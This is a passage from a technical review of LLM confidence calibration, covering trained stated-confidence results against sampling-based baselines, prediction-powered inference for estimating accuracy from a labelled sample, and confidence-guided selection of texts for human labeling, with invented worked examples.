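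The training questions came from WildHallucinations, a collection of people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on biographies (Bios) and on subjects from PopQA, neither of which they used in training. The table shows Llama's results when it rated fixed text. It uses a version of ECE for graded marks and gives the rank correlation between confidence and grade.

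| Method | ECE, training source | ECE, Bios | ECE, PopQA | Rank correlation, training source | Rank correlation, Bios | Rank correlation, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.253 | 0.221 | 0.134 | 0.108 | 0.183 |
| Agreement among repeated texts (LUQ) | 0.215 | 0.295 | 0.232 | 0.568 | 0.638 | 0.625 |
| Trained stated confidence | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.628 |

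The improvement carried over to both unfamiliar datasets. Compared with LUQ, which measures agreement among repeated texts, the trained model was better calibrated, but its ranking was almost identical. LUQ had no graded examples to learn from, so recalibrating it on the same grades might have closed much of the gap. The trained model's clearest advantage is speed, since it writes its scores along with the text and ran about 20 times faster than LUQ.

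Other results were weaker. For Gemma on PopQA, the same training gave an ECE of 0.181, worse than LUQ's 0.151. On TriviaQA, which requires short answers instead of paragraphs, the better of the trained Llama versions had an AUROC of 0.712, below the 0.734 for agreement among ten samples but above the 0.500 for untrained ratings. The whole project used about 1,500 hours of processor time, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

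Zhang and colleagues did not test invalid cues or events after the knowledge cutoff. The reward can teach a model to ignore a cue only if the cue varies across the training examples without affecting the grades. It can teach a model to doubt stale knowledge only if some examples contain such knowledge.

Training can make confidence ratings worse, as Cacioli's run on Gemma 3 4B shows. The target rating for each question depended on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The planned training set kept only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly every target was high and the model had little chance to learn when to express low confidence. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In an unplanned second attempt that also included the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions and from 0.535 to 0.616 on MMLU. But the model then gave almost no ratings except 5% and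 95%, and its trivia accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

### Estimating an average from a labelled sample

A researcher who needs only an average, such as accuracy before and after a cutoff, does not have to repair individual scores. It is enough to mark a random sample of answers and use the model's scores to make the estimate more precise. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose there are *N* answers with scores *f*, and a person marks a random sample of *n* of them, with *y* equal to 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The estimate of accuracy is

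$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} (y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the average score over all answers. The second measures the scores' error in the marked sample, so it removes the overconfidence *b*(*z*) in the earlier bias formula.

In the same invented example, suppose scores average 0.78 in both periods but now vary between answers. Each period has 10,000 answers, and a person marks 200 of them.

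| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all 10,000 answers | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mean score, marked answers | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Share right, marked answers | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Correction | +0.03 | −0.14 |
| Estimated accuracy | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The scores alone show no change, while the corrected estimates show a fall of 17 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, the margin of error for that fall is 7.8 points, compared with 8.6 points using the 400 marks alone. Including the scores therefore makes the estimate slightly more precise without biasing it, even though they did not reflect the fall.

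This method passes both tests for the average, because the random sample captures every cause of error, including those nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. The sample must also come from the period in question, so a researcher studying forecasts still has to wait for the outcomes.

### Choosing which cases people label

The model's confidence can also help decide where human labels are most useful. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, developed such a method for studies in which a model labels texts, for example as polite or impolite. Here *f* is the model's label, *y* is a person's label, and confidence affects only the choice of texts. The estimate of the average label is

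$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lambda f_i + (y_i - \lambda f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

where π<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a person labels text *i*, and ξ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that happens and 0 if it does not. Dividing by π<sub>i</sub> makes up for the uneven sampling. If a text had a 20% chance of selection, its correction counts five times. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model's labels, and the method chooses the value that minimises the expected error.

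The best probability of sampling an item for human labeling is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error in the model's label. That error is unknown in advance, so a separate predictor estimates it from the model's stated confidence and learns from the human labels as they come in.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts and is wrong on 4% of the 800 where it is confident and 36% of the other 200. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so a text from the second group should be three times as likely to go to a person for labeling. With a budget of 210 human labels, the chances are 15% and 45%. With λ at 1, the variance of the estimate is about 31% lower than if every text had a 21% chance.

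If confidence were uninformative and the model were wrong equally often in both groups, the same uneven sampling would raise the variance by about 27% compared with even sampling, though the estimate would still be unbiased. Gligorić and colleagues guarantee that using the model's labels is at least as good as ignoring them under the same sampling rule, but uneven sampling can still do worse than even sampling. The error predictor limits this loss because it can learn that confidence is uninformative.

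Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on politeness, stance on global warming and political bias in the media. It reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each case, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time. Treating the model's labels as human labels could lead to highly inaccurate estimates. Stated confidence tracked accuracy in all three settings, which made it easier for the method to save labels.

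The method fails if some texts have no chance of selection. A company that sends only low-confidence answers for human review has this problem, because it never checks the answers it accepts. If accuracy falls after a cutoff while confidence stays high, its reviewers won't see the new errors. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a fraction of the high-confidence answers. If the company checked a random one in fifty of its accepted answers, it could estimate the error rate among all of them, however poor the confidence score.
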